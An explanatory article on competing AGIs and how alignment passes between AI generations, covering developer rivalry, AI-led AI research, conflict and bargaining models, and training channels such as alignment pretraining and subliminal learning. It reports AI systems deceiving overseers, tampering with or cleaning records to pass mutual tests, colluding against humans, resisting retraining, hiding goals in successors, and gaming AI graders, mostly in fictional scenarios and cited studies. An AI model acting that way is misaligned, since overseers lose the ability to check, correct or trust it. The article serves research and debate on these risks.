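# Competing AGIs and the passing of alignment from one generation of AI to the next

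## Several AGIs at once, and AI systems that help build the next ones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Its risks may well be more complicated than those of a single system built once, because several developers could reach AGI at about the same time, and each could use the AI it already has to build the next one. An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves intend or value. Developers would have to keep their systems aligned while racing one another, and preserve that alignment from each system to the next.

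The problem depends on developers staying close together in capability and on AI doing a good part of the work of building AI. A company with a ten-year lead could test its systems for as long as it liked. While people do the work of building AI themselves, an old system has few ways to shape a new one. In 2026 both conditions hold in part, and there is data on each.

### One power or several

A unipolar scenario is a future in which one AI, or one actor with AI, can dictate to all others. In a multipolar scenario, several AGIs or their owners hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasted a world under a single top-level decision-maker, which he called a singleton, with a world where power stays divided. Some people use "multipolar" more loosely. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry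 by Raemon and Dakara on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), applies the term to any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which includes the world today.

Competition between AI developers is different from competition between the AIs themselves. Developers compete for customers, investors, staff and chips, with AI systems as their product. AIs would compete by bargaining with, outbidding or sabotaging one another, on behalf of different owners or for aims of their own. Either kind can occur without the other, since rival companies could sell AIs that never interact, and AIs from a single company could work against each other for different customers. Rivalry between developers affects how carefully people build and test a system before release, while rivalry between AIs affects which systems, with which aims, gain resources afterwards.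 An agreement among companies to slow down would therefore ease the pressure on testing but might not affect competition between AIs already released.

People disagree about whether several AGIs would be safer than one. But developers may not get to choose, and for now they are close to one another in capability.

### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a look back at which model had the highest score at each date, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the first of 17 leading models through June 2026. The median stay at the top since then is about seven weeks. These are the six longest leads:

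| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 98 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 10, 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 61 |

The seven-week figure makes the race look closer than it was, because it counts models, and some were replaced by another model from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days in a row, and GPT-5 likewise replaced o3-pro. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and some of these increases are well within the margin of error.

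But if the scores are too close to rank, the developers are close. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, both with error ranges of about 158 to 170.

The Arena leaderboard compares companies' models by asking people to vote on which of two models answered better and converting the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives the March 2026 ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI, with the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek at 1,449 and 1,424. Under the standard chess formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 times in 100, compared with about 61 times in 100 against DeepSeek's. The votes measure what people like, which is only loosely related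 to whether a model could help build its successor.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anybody can run or modify them, trail the leading models. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at four months for January to May 2026, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The more recent gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's method favors the open models, because it re-estimates the scores many times from resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

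Open models may lag by more than six months. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and the index leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models, which are sometimes their best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) gives the newest figure, six to seven months, but only for cyber capabilities. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found Chinese models a similar distance behind, at seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

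A handful of companies are within weeks of each other, and a wider field is within a year. How reassuring or worrying this is depends on how fast the leaders move. A four-month lag is small if four months of research adds 8 points. If AI starts doing the research, and four months produces the progress that used to take years, the same lag could mean a very large gap in capability, and a race among several companies could end with only one still in contention. But the followers could also automate their research, or copy the leaders. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and the answer depends on how much of AI research AI can do.

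### AI that helps build AI

A successor is a newer AI system that an older one helped to design, train or test. Writing some of the training code counts as helping. A chain of successors that starts from one system or one developer is a lineage, and Anthropic's Claude models are becoming one. Recursive self-improvement is a much more demanding term for a loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, with little human work. In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

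Big models can already build smaller ones on their own, and other big ones with human help, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026). One example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works at Anthropic. He had spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot, about as capable as 2019's GPT-2, to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to an hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to an hour and 39 minutes five days after that. The agent used ordinary techniques that Karpathy had missed, such as better starting values for the training run.

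The most detailed figures from inside a leading developer come from Anthropic. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs code by itself. If anything, 80% is an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line and AI also wrote some of the untraced ones. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

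Anthropic says the eightfold increase in its code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with its newest model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, assumed that a line of code is as good and as terse as it was before 2025. He found that under standard economic models, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). He offers this as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. His assumption about quality is also open to doubt, because many at Anthropic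 thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and only roughly equal to it by mid-2026.

Research also involves deciding what to try, and the evidence that AI can do this is more mixed than the evidence on coding. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

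In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Its best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic picked these moments because the human had chosen poorly, and a separate Claude judged the answers. Where the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

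In September 2026 Anthropic published figures showing that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. The term comes from a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, "leads", the AI does most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large chunks under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

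Anthropic also made this measurement itself, by going through its own Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The measurement covers only that company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Part of the jump may also come from the cutoff for "leads", because a task that moves from slightly below it to slightly above it adds its full weight to the 26%.

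*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes critics who doubt that Anthropic wants the slowdown it floated in its June post. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the post, and a firm about to sell shares gains from looking close to a breakthrough. This motive is a reason to treat the exact levels with caution, but a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the trend, which appears in the code, the experiments and Karpathy's chatbot.

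### What passes down the chain

The definition of alignment refers to what people intend or value, and the two can differ. An AI that follows a particular person's intent does what that person means by an instruction, whether or not the result is good. An AI that shares human values cares about the things people care about and may refuse an instruction that goes against those values. If a company asked for help defrauding its customers, a perfectly intent-following system would help, while a value-sharing one would decline.

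When told to build a successor, an AI system that follows intent will build what its developer asks for, so the successor is only as good as the request and the developer's ability to tell whether the result meets it. A system that shares human values might notice a flaw that nobody asked about, but if its values are slightly wrong, it might build the error into the successor and resist when people try to remove it. Many researchers therefore also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning willing to let their overseers correct, retrain or shut them down. Following intent also doesn't prevent conflict between AIs. If rivals each own an AI that does exactly what they want, the AIs will be as much at odds as their owners are.

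Successor alignment is the problem an AI faces in building a more capable system that shares its aims, or the aims it was given. *Successor alignment*, another Alignment Forum entry, by elifland and niplav, considers only alignment to the aims of the AI that builds the successors. People should hope that AI succeeds if it is itself aligned with them, but otherwise its success would be a disaster, because every later system in the lineage would inherit the wrong aims.

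System 1 helps train system 2, system 2 helps train system 3, and people check less at each step. As a result, what each new system pursues depends more and more on what the earlier systems pursued and how well they passed it on.

People are already checking less of the work themselves. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Raj reports that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before it goes through, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This may be a sensible way to use scarce attention, and it's surely better than having people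 skim a random sample, but it makes human review depend on how well the automated filter chooses what people see.

Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misbehavior of today's models compounds as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". It also considers it possible that the models find solutions people have missed, or stop when they should. In the bad case, the result could be value drift, in which aims change over time or over generations without anyone choosing the change. It could also be value lock-in, in which the aims that govern the future can no longer change, and that would be just as bad if the aims were wrong when they became fixed.

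Competition may also weaken alignment. Aligning a system takes time or money, or makes the system less capable. Researchers call this the alignment tax, and a developer that accepts it while its rivals don't may fall behind. When AIs themselves compete, the systems that gain the most resources need not be the ones with the best aims.

Competition may leave developers too little time for testing. Delaying a finished model by two months for more testing would take up more time than the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company alone would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

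## Whether several competing AGIs are safer than one

If the leading developers stay within weeks of one another, the world may get several AGIs whether or not people think that is wise. The argument for having several is that if one turns out to have the wrong aims, people can turn to the others. The arguments against it are that several AGIs would end up at war, or that competition would push people aside even if no AI attacked anyone.

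### A tenth of the AIs or one chance in ten

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity is more likely to survive among many AGIs than under one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others and becomes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), it has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large number of AGIs survive, close to 10% of them will be aligned. Even a weak humanity might then have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in international relations.

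If all AGIs are equally strong and each has a 10% chance of being aligned, aligned AIs will hold 10% of the power on average, however many AGIs there are. But with a single AGI, they will hold either all of the power or none, while in a large population they will almost certainly hold about a tenth. Many AGIs are therefore better than one only if people value a near-certain tenth of the power more than a 10% chance of all of it.

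That depends on how many allies people need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that a "critical mass" of AGIs must be aligned, without putting a number on it. For ten AGIs, each with an independent 10% chance, the odds work out like this:

| Allies that people need, out of ten AGIs | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

With a single AGI, people have a 10% chance of being protected. With ten, their chance is higher if two allied AGIs are enough to protect them, and lower if they need three.

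The table's figures depend on each AGI's alignment being independent of the others'. If all ten developers instead used the same training method, with a 10% chance of working, and failures were fully correlated, either all ten AGIs would be aligned or none would be. The chance of having at least one aligned AGI would fall from 65% to 10%, the same as with a single AGI, and in the other 90% of cases people would face ten misaligned systems instead of one.

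Real developers are probably somewhere in between. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text, so they could easily all miss the same flaw. But they also make different choices. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argues in its commentary that a close race produces a wider variety of AIs. Its author expects this to raise both the chance that somebody builds an aligned AGI and the chance that somebody builds a misaligned one.

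Counting allies also assumes that an aligned AGI is as strong as any other. It might be weaker if its developer accepted an alignment tax that rivals avoided. The same commentary lists advantages on both sides. An aligned AI can truthfully say that it can be trusted, and it may have people's support, including their computing power. A misaligned AI can exploit any field in which causing harm is easier than preventing it, and it doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law. The value of human support depends on whether people can tell which AIs deserve it, and in the scenario many people can't.

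The thought experiment also leaves out alliances among the misaligned AGIs. Nine AGIs with different bad aims could all see people as an obstacle, and they could work together if each expected to gain more from dividing the world than from fighting over it. The one aligned AGI would then face all nine at once.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry more about the opposite case, in which the AGIs fight one another for a long time and humanity ends up as a "civilian casualty". They tentatively prefer several AGIs to one, but concede that if such conflict is likely enough, people might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single AGI.

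### Whether several AGIs would stay several

Additional AGIs provide this insurance only if they survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between the first AGI and the second. They assume that both are strategic and seek power, which may not be true of every AGI. The first wants to disable the second before the second can interfere with its plans, and the second wants to have a defense ready in time.

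Let A be the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, D the time it takes to set up a defense, and L the second AGI's lag behind the first. Each AGI also needs some time T after it comes into existence before it can do either. The first can strike at time T + A, and the second is safe from time L + T + D. T is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so only one AGI survives if

A < L + D.

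The lag favors the attacker, so the second AGI's defense must be faster than the attack by at least the length of the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical examples. If the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and defense takes about 3 days, a single survivor is nearly certain. If the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and defense still takes about 3 days, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3%.

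This makes the closeness of today's developers less reassuring. A lead of several weeks is short in business, but it would be long if an AGI could plan and carry out an attack in days. How much the lag matters depends on how long an attack would take, which nobody knows.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward the view that attacks are faster than defenses, at least in hacking. An attacker needs one hole that the defender hasn't found, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. The advantage may shift if defenders invest enough to find almost every hole, since attackers would then have little left to use.

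They then let the AGIs choose what to do. If a failed attack does the attacker little harm, an AGI that knows it is ahead should almost always attack. But an AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, because a stronger rival may attack it while it is preparing its own attack. More rivals strengthen this effect, since an attacker has to beat all of them to end up alone. A group of AGIs is therefore less likely to be reduced to one if the group is large and no AGI in it knows its rank. By this reasoning, public rankings of AI models do a little harm.

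### Obedient AGIs with many owners

An AGI that does what its owner wants would attack only if its owner told it to. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that this is little comfort, because only one owner has to order an attack.

Herd expects the first aligned AGIs to follow instructions, partly because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. Such an AGI is also probably easier to build than one that shares human values, and its owners can correct mistakes along the way.

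The owners of the first AGI could order it to stop everyone else from building one, which alignment researchers call a pivotal act. Herd expects AI to improve gradually enough that the first AGI will have no clean way to do this. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the owners may not dare to try it.

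If nobody stops the spread of AGIs that can improve themselves, more and more people will own one. Any owner could tell their AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, use these to become more intelligent, and attack once it has a weapon that the others can't stop. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. When people play the game repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd thinks AGI owners would have no next round because whoever attacks first would probably win, which means that decent owners who hope for peace would lose to vicious ones.

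The more owners there are, the more likely an attack becomes. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of ordering an attack in any year, independently of the rest. With nine owners, as many as there are nuclear powers, the chance that at least one orders an attack is about 9% a year. With 100 owners, it is about 63%.

More AGIs make it more likely that at least one is a reliable ally, but also that at least one has an owner who wants a war. Which effect matters more depends on whether one good AGI can protect everybody or one bad one can ruin everybody. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider value-sharing AGIs, while Herd considers AGIs that only follow their owners' intent.

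Herd's claim that the first attacker would probably win is open to doubt. He cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre, who specifies that the decisive weapon must favor either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that an owner must be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. If self-improvement takes enormous datacenters, an owner can't easily hide it. Herd answers that an AGI could move its factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, but that would surely take time and materials that others might notice. An owner who hides an AGI also can't know whether somebody else is hiding a better one, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, that sort of doubt favors defense. If victims can strike back after a first attack, the game also no longer looks like a single round.

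Herd raises several objections to his own argument. A few owners with similar values could together stop AGI from spreading further, and the nuclear standoff, which resembles his scenario, hasn't ended in war. A coalition of AGIs could also keep everybody under surveillance, though this might require people to give up their privacy. After discussing the post with readers, he concluded that people could survive with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs came up with ways of cooperating that no human has thought of. He also came to expect that the first owners would foresee this danger and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hopes they would instead declare a moratorium and share the benefits of their AGI widely. In either case, a world with a growing number of AGIs would be temporary.

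### Harm without a culprit

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes disasters in which, unlike in Herd's argument, nobody gives the order to attack. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course no matter who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member not to come.

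Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the idea, describes it in terms of markets. Commenting as tkgilbert, he writes that roles such as producer and consumer explain what happens better than particular firms' choices do.

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they no longer need anything from outside. They sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they do harm. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up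 the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers first. In another, banks automate to keep up and some governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter ones give in or decline. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce removes whoever is slow, including people. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual AIs might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

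An aligned company could automate everything, trade at full speed and still use its profits as its human shareholders wished, which would include protecting the air and water they need. But in Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks that training has tuned for productive business practices, so his disaster does involve misaligned AIs.

Aligning each company with its shareholders would remove only part of the danger. When a company pollutes, its owners get all of the profit and suffer only a small part of the harm, so an AI that served them faithfully might pollute too. Rules can fix this if governments can still enforce them, and Critch himself cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards instead of lowering them.

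*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might stop trying to serve their citizens. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has much more reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content than one that lives on taxes from AI profits.

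Competition would drive the change, as it does in Critch's story. A company that insists on close human oversight loses to one that lets AI decide. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the replacement. The richest AI companies then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens people's ability to protect themselves. Nobody has to intend any of this, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents together.

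Income from shares, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues grant this but point out that people could be rich and still lose their say in what the economy does. In their worse case, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

The century of steady labor shares can support either side. It shows that human work has kept its place through much automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks while people moved on to harder ones, whereas AI may do the harder ones as well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts like theirs, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The warning is weaker if progress stalls or people halt it. Kulveit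 and colleagues use mechanisms and examples to explain why people might fail to halt it, but nobody has yet observed the whole process.

Gradual disempowerment is also not clearly a reason to prefer one AGI. A single AGI, or its owner, could order an end to the competition, but would need other people's work and consent even less than competing companies do. The argument favors one AGI over many only if that one is aligned with people in general. It does show that having many AGIs, each obedient to somebody, doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence.

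### Bargains between rival AIs

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, where agents that want the same thing fail to act together; conflict, where agents with different aims act against each other; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. Herd fears conflict, which a treaty between rival AIs could prevent. But if the AIs are misaligned, the treaty is itself collusion.

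Rival AIs might prefer a treaty because war is wasteful, which is often why states prefer one. Suppose one AI would beat another 70% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The stronger AI can then expect 56% of the original total from war (0.7 × 0.8), and the weaker one 24% (0.3 × 0.8). Both do better under any split that gives the stronger AI more than 56% and the weaker one more than 24%, which leaves 20% to bargain over.

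Keeping the agreement is harder. If one AI is growing faster than the other, it may be able to break the deal safely next year, so the other has a reason to attack now. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario written as a best guess about the coming years, describes a way around this. An American company and a Chinese one each have a superintelligence, and the two AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce their treaty. In one of the story's two endings, Consensus-1 puts the treaty ahead of any later orders and any attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their AI chips with chips that can run only Consensus-1.

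The gradual exchange is meant to make trust unnecessary. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its chips are new, it has to fight those chips as well as all of the other side's infrastructure. Either side can hide a few datacenters, but once Consensus-1 runs on most of that side's chips, it will search for them.

*AI 2027* has a different treaty in each ending. In the "race" ending, both superintelligences are misaligned, and the treaty has them build a joint successor, Consensus-1. They tell their governments that it will want both countries to flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It waits until nobody can resist, then kills nearly everyone in 2030. Having two AGIs didn't protect people in this scenario, because the two merged into one.

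In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned with its overseers and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is not. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space for the Americans and their allies, DeepCent-2 gets the rest, and the Chinese leadership gets a decoy treaty. Having one aligned AI in the negotiation protected the people it served but not the Chinese, whose own AI was misaligned.

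*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* adds a third AI to the bargain. Elara-3 is aligned and backed by the United States, and its side would probably win a war against two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2. It still accepts only 25% of space, while Deep-2 gets 50% and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather take a small share than risk losing everything, while its opponents are willing to gamble. This bargaining outcome seems plausible, because an AI that cares about people has more to lose from a war fought among them, which can weaken its bargaining position.

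### Checking the AIs and the treaty

An aligned AI can help only if people know which one it is, and having several AGIs should make it easier to tell, because rivals can examine each other. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and designs tests for it. The Chinese run the tests with older models, which report that DeepCent-2 is fine. But DeepCent-2 has been running datacenter security and may have tampered with the tests, so the talks between the US and China go nowhere.

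In the 2026 scenario, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, with full access to each other's records. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already cleaned up its records, and it casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 to leave the human experts unsure. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned, but by then a copy of Agent-4 is in China. Even so, the ambiguous result is probably better than what the government would have learned from Agent-4 alone.

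The joint system needs checking too. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that nobody could build such a system today, but that it will be easy once people can align superintelligences, since an AI that can be given one set of principles can be given a treaty instead. This assumes a solution to one of the hardest problems in the field. If an AI's values are spread throughout its network, two AIs can't simply extract theirs and average them. Unless both can confirm that the successor will want what they agreed on, they may prefer to fight, or to draw lots to decide which survives. In the 2026 scenario, even the AIs that design Consensus-1 are not entirely sure that it will honor their deal.

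In that story, exchanging the chips takes most of a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing, cut high-speed cables between the remaining chips, and search for hidden datacenters and weapons labs. These measures are crude, but human inspectors can check them. Human leaders rely on the AIs that built Consensus-1 because they can't check its aims themselves.

Fiction can show how such a bargain might work and where it might fail, but not how likely any of it is. The two stories also don't confirm each other, because Consensus-1 in the 2026 scenario comes from *AI 2027*. The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect a fact about the world or the limits of his imagination.

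A system that puts a treaty ahead of later orders and retraining is, by design, not corrigible. If the treaty is bad, or Consensus-1 learned it slightly wrong, nobody can fix the mistake once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips, and the result is value lock-in. The signatories could reserve a joint right to amend the treaty, but then each would have to trust the other not to gain control of that right by trickery or force, and Consensus-1 was built to remove the need for such trust.

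## How one generation of AI shapes the next

Developers build a language model in stages. They start with a network whose weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are random. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Finally, developers test the model and decide whether to release it.

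An older model can take part at every stage, through five main channels:

| Channel | What can pass to the successor | Who can see it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text that older models wrote or that describes AI | Facts, style, and expectations about how an AI behaves | Staff can search the text, but nobody can read it all | Accounts of AIs behaving badly become a pattern to follow |
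| Distillation, in which a student model copies a teacher model's answers | Skills, habits, and traits that the answers never mention | Anyone with the answers can read them, but the trait may not show | Filters catch open signs of a bad trait and miss hidden ones |
| AI grading during reinforcement learning | The grader's preferences, including its mistakes | Staff can read the grader's instructions and a sample of its scores | The successor learns to please the grader instead of doing the task |
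| Training code and practice tasks | A definition of success | Human engineers and AI reviewers read the code | A flawed task or script rewards the wrong behavior |
| Tests that decide release | The testers' idea of a good model | Test staff, and sometimes outside evaluators | The tests miss faults that the older model shares or can't recognize |

The tests shape the successor even though they don't change any weights. If developers train twenty versions and release the one with the highest score, they select for whatever raises the score.

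### Text about how AIs behave

Some pretraining text comes from older models, because people publish what chatbots write for them. Other text describes AI, from research papers to novels about machines that turn against their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions change how a model behaves.

Researchers pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One version got ordinary web text. Another got the same text without the roughly 9% of documents that a blocklist flagged as about AI. The other two got ordinary text mixed with about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one version's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. Six existing language models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in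 all.

To test the results, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals that its developers specified, or give it the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the questions, while the researchers held the other questions back. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

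| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model improved on the held-back questions, so it is unlikely to have just memorized the right answers. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the good documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, while a model that has read almost nothing about AI has no such example to follow.

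All four models then received the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 36 points before this further training and 25 points after, so most of the effect remained.

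The model that had read about badly behaved AIs ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If so, models don't simply copy the behavior described in their pretraining text, and a developer can't predict how the final model will behave from the tone of the documents alone.

A developer can also use this method late in pretraining. When good documents were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished model chose the misaligned action about 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they were included throughout. The alignment tax was small, averaging 2 to 4 points across seven capability benchmarks.

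It's much less clear whether the effect would hold in a leading company's model. The models in the experiment were small, and they were tested on choices between two written options, which show little about what an AI would do over hours of work with real tools. The later training also included no reinforcement learning. Leading companies use a lot of it, and it could plausibly weaken the effect more than training on example conversations did.

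### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation trains a new model to copy an old one's answers, which passes on the old model's skills with relatively little compute. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that it can also transmit traits unrelated to those answers.

In the main experiment of "Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025), researchers told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurs when the first model writes code or reasoning instead of numbers, and the trait passed on can be misaligned behavior instead of a favorite animal.

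Reading the lists wouldn't reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the signal mostly to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student prevents most of the transfer. But a developer has to compare the teacher with others that have different traits to find them, which is hard when nobody suspects the trait.

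*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside the student. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts the numbers inside its network in a consistent direction. A student that learns from the teacher's lists learns to shift its own numbers in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid this shift, the student lost more than half of its acquired preference.

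They also found that the strength of this direction predicts which traits will pass to students. In one model, pushing the model toward any of four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't make it prefer that animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. A developer could use the same test to check whether a known bad trait is likely to spread.

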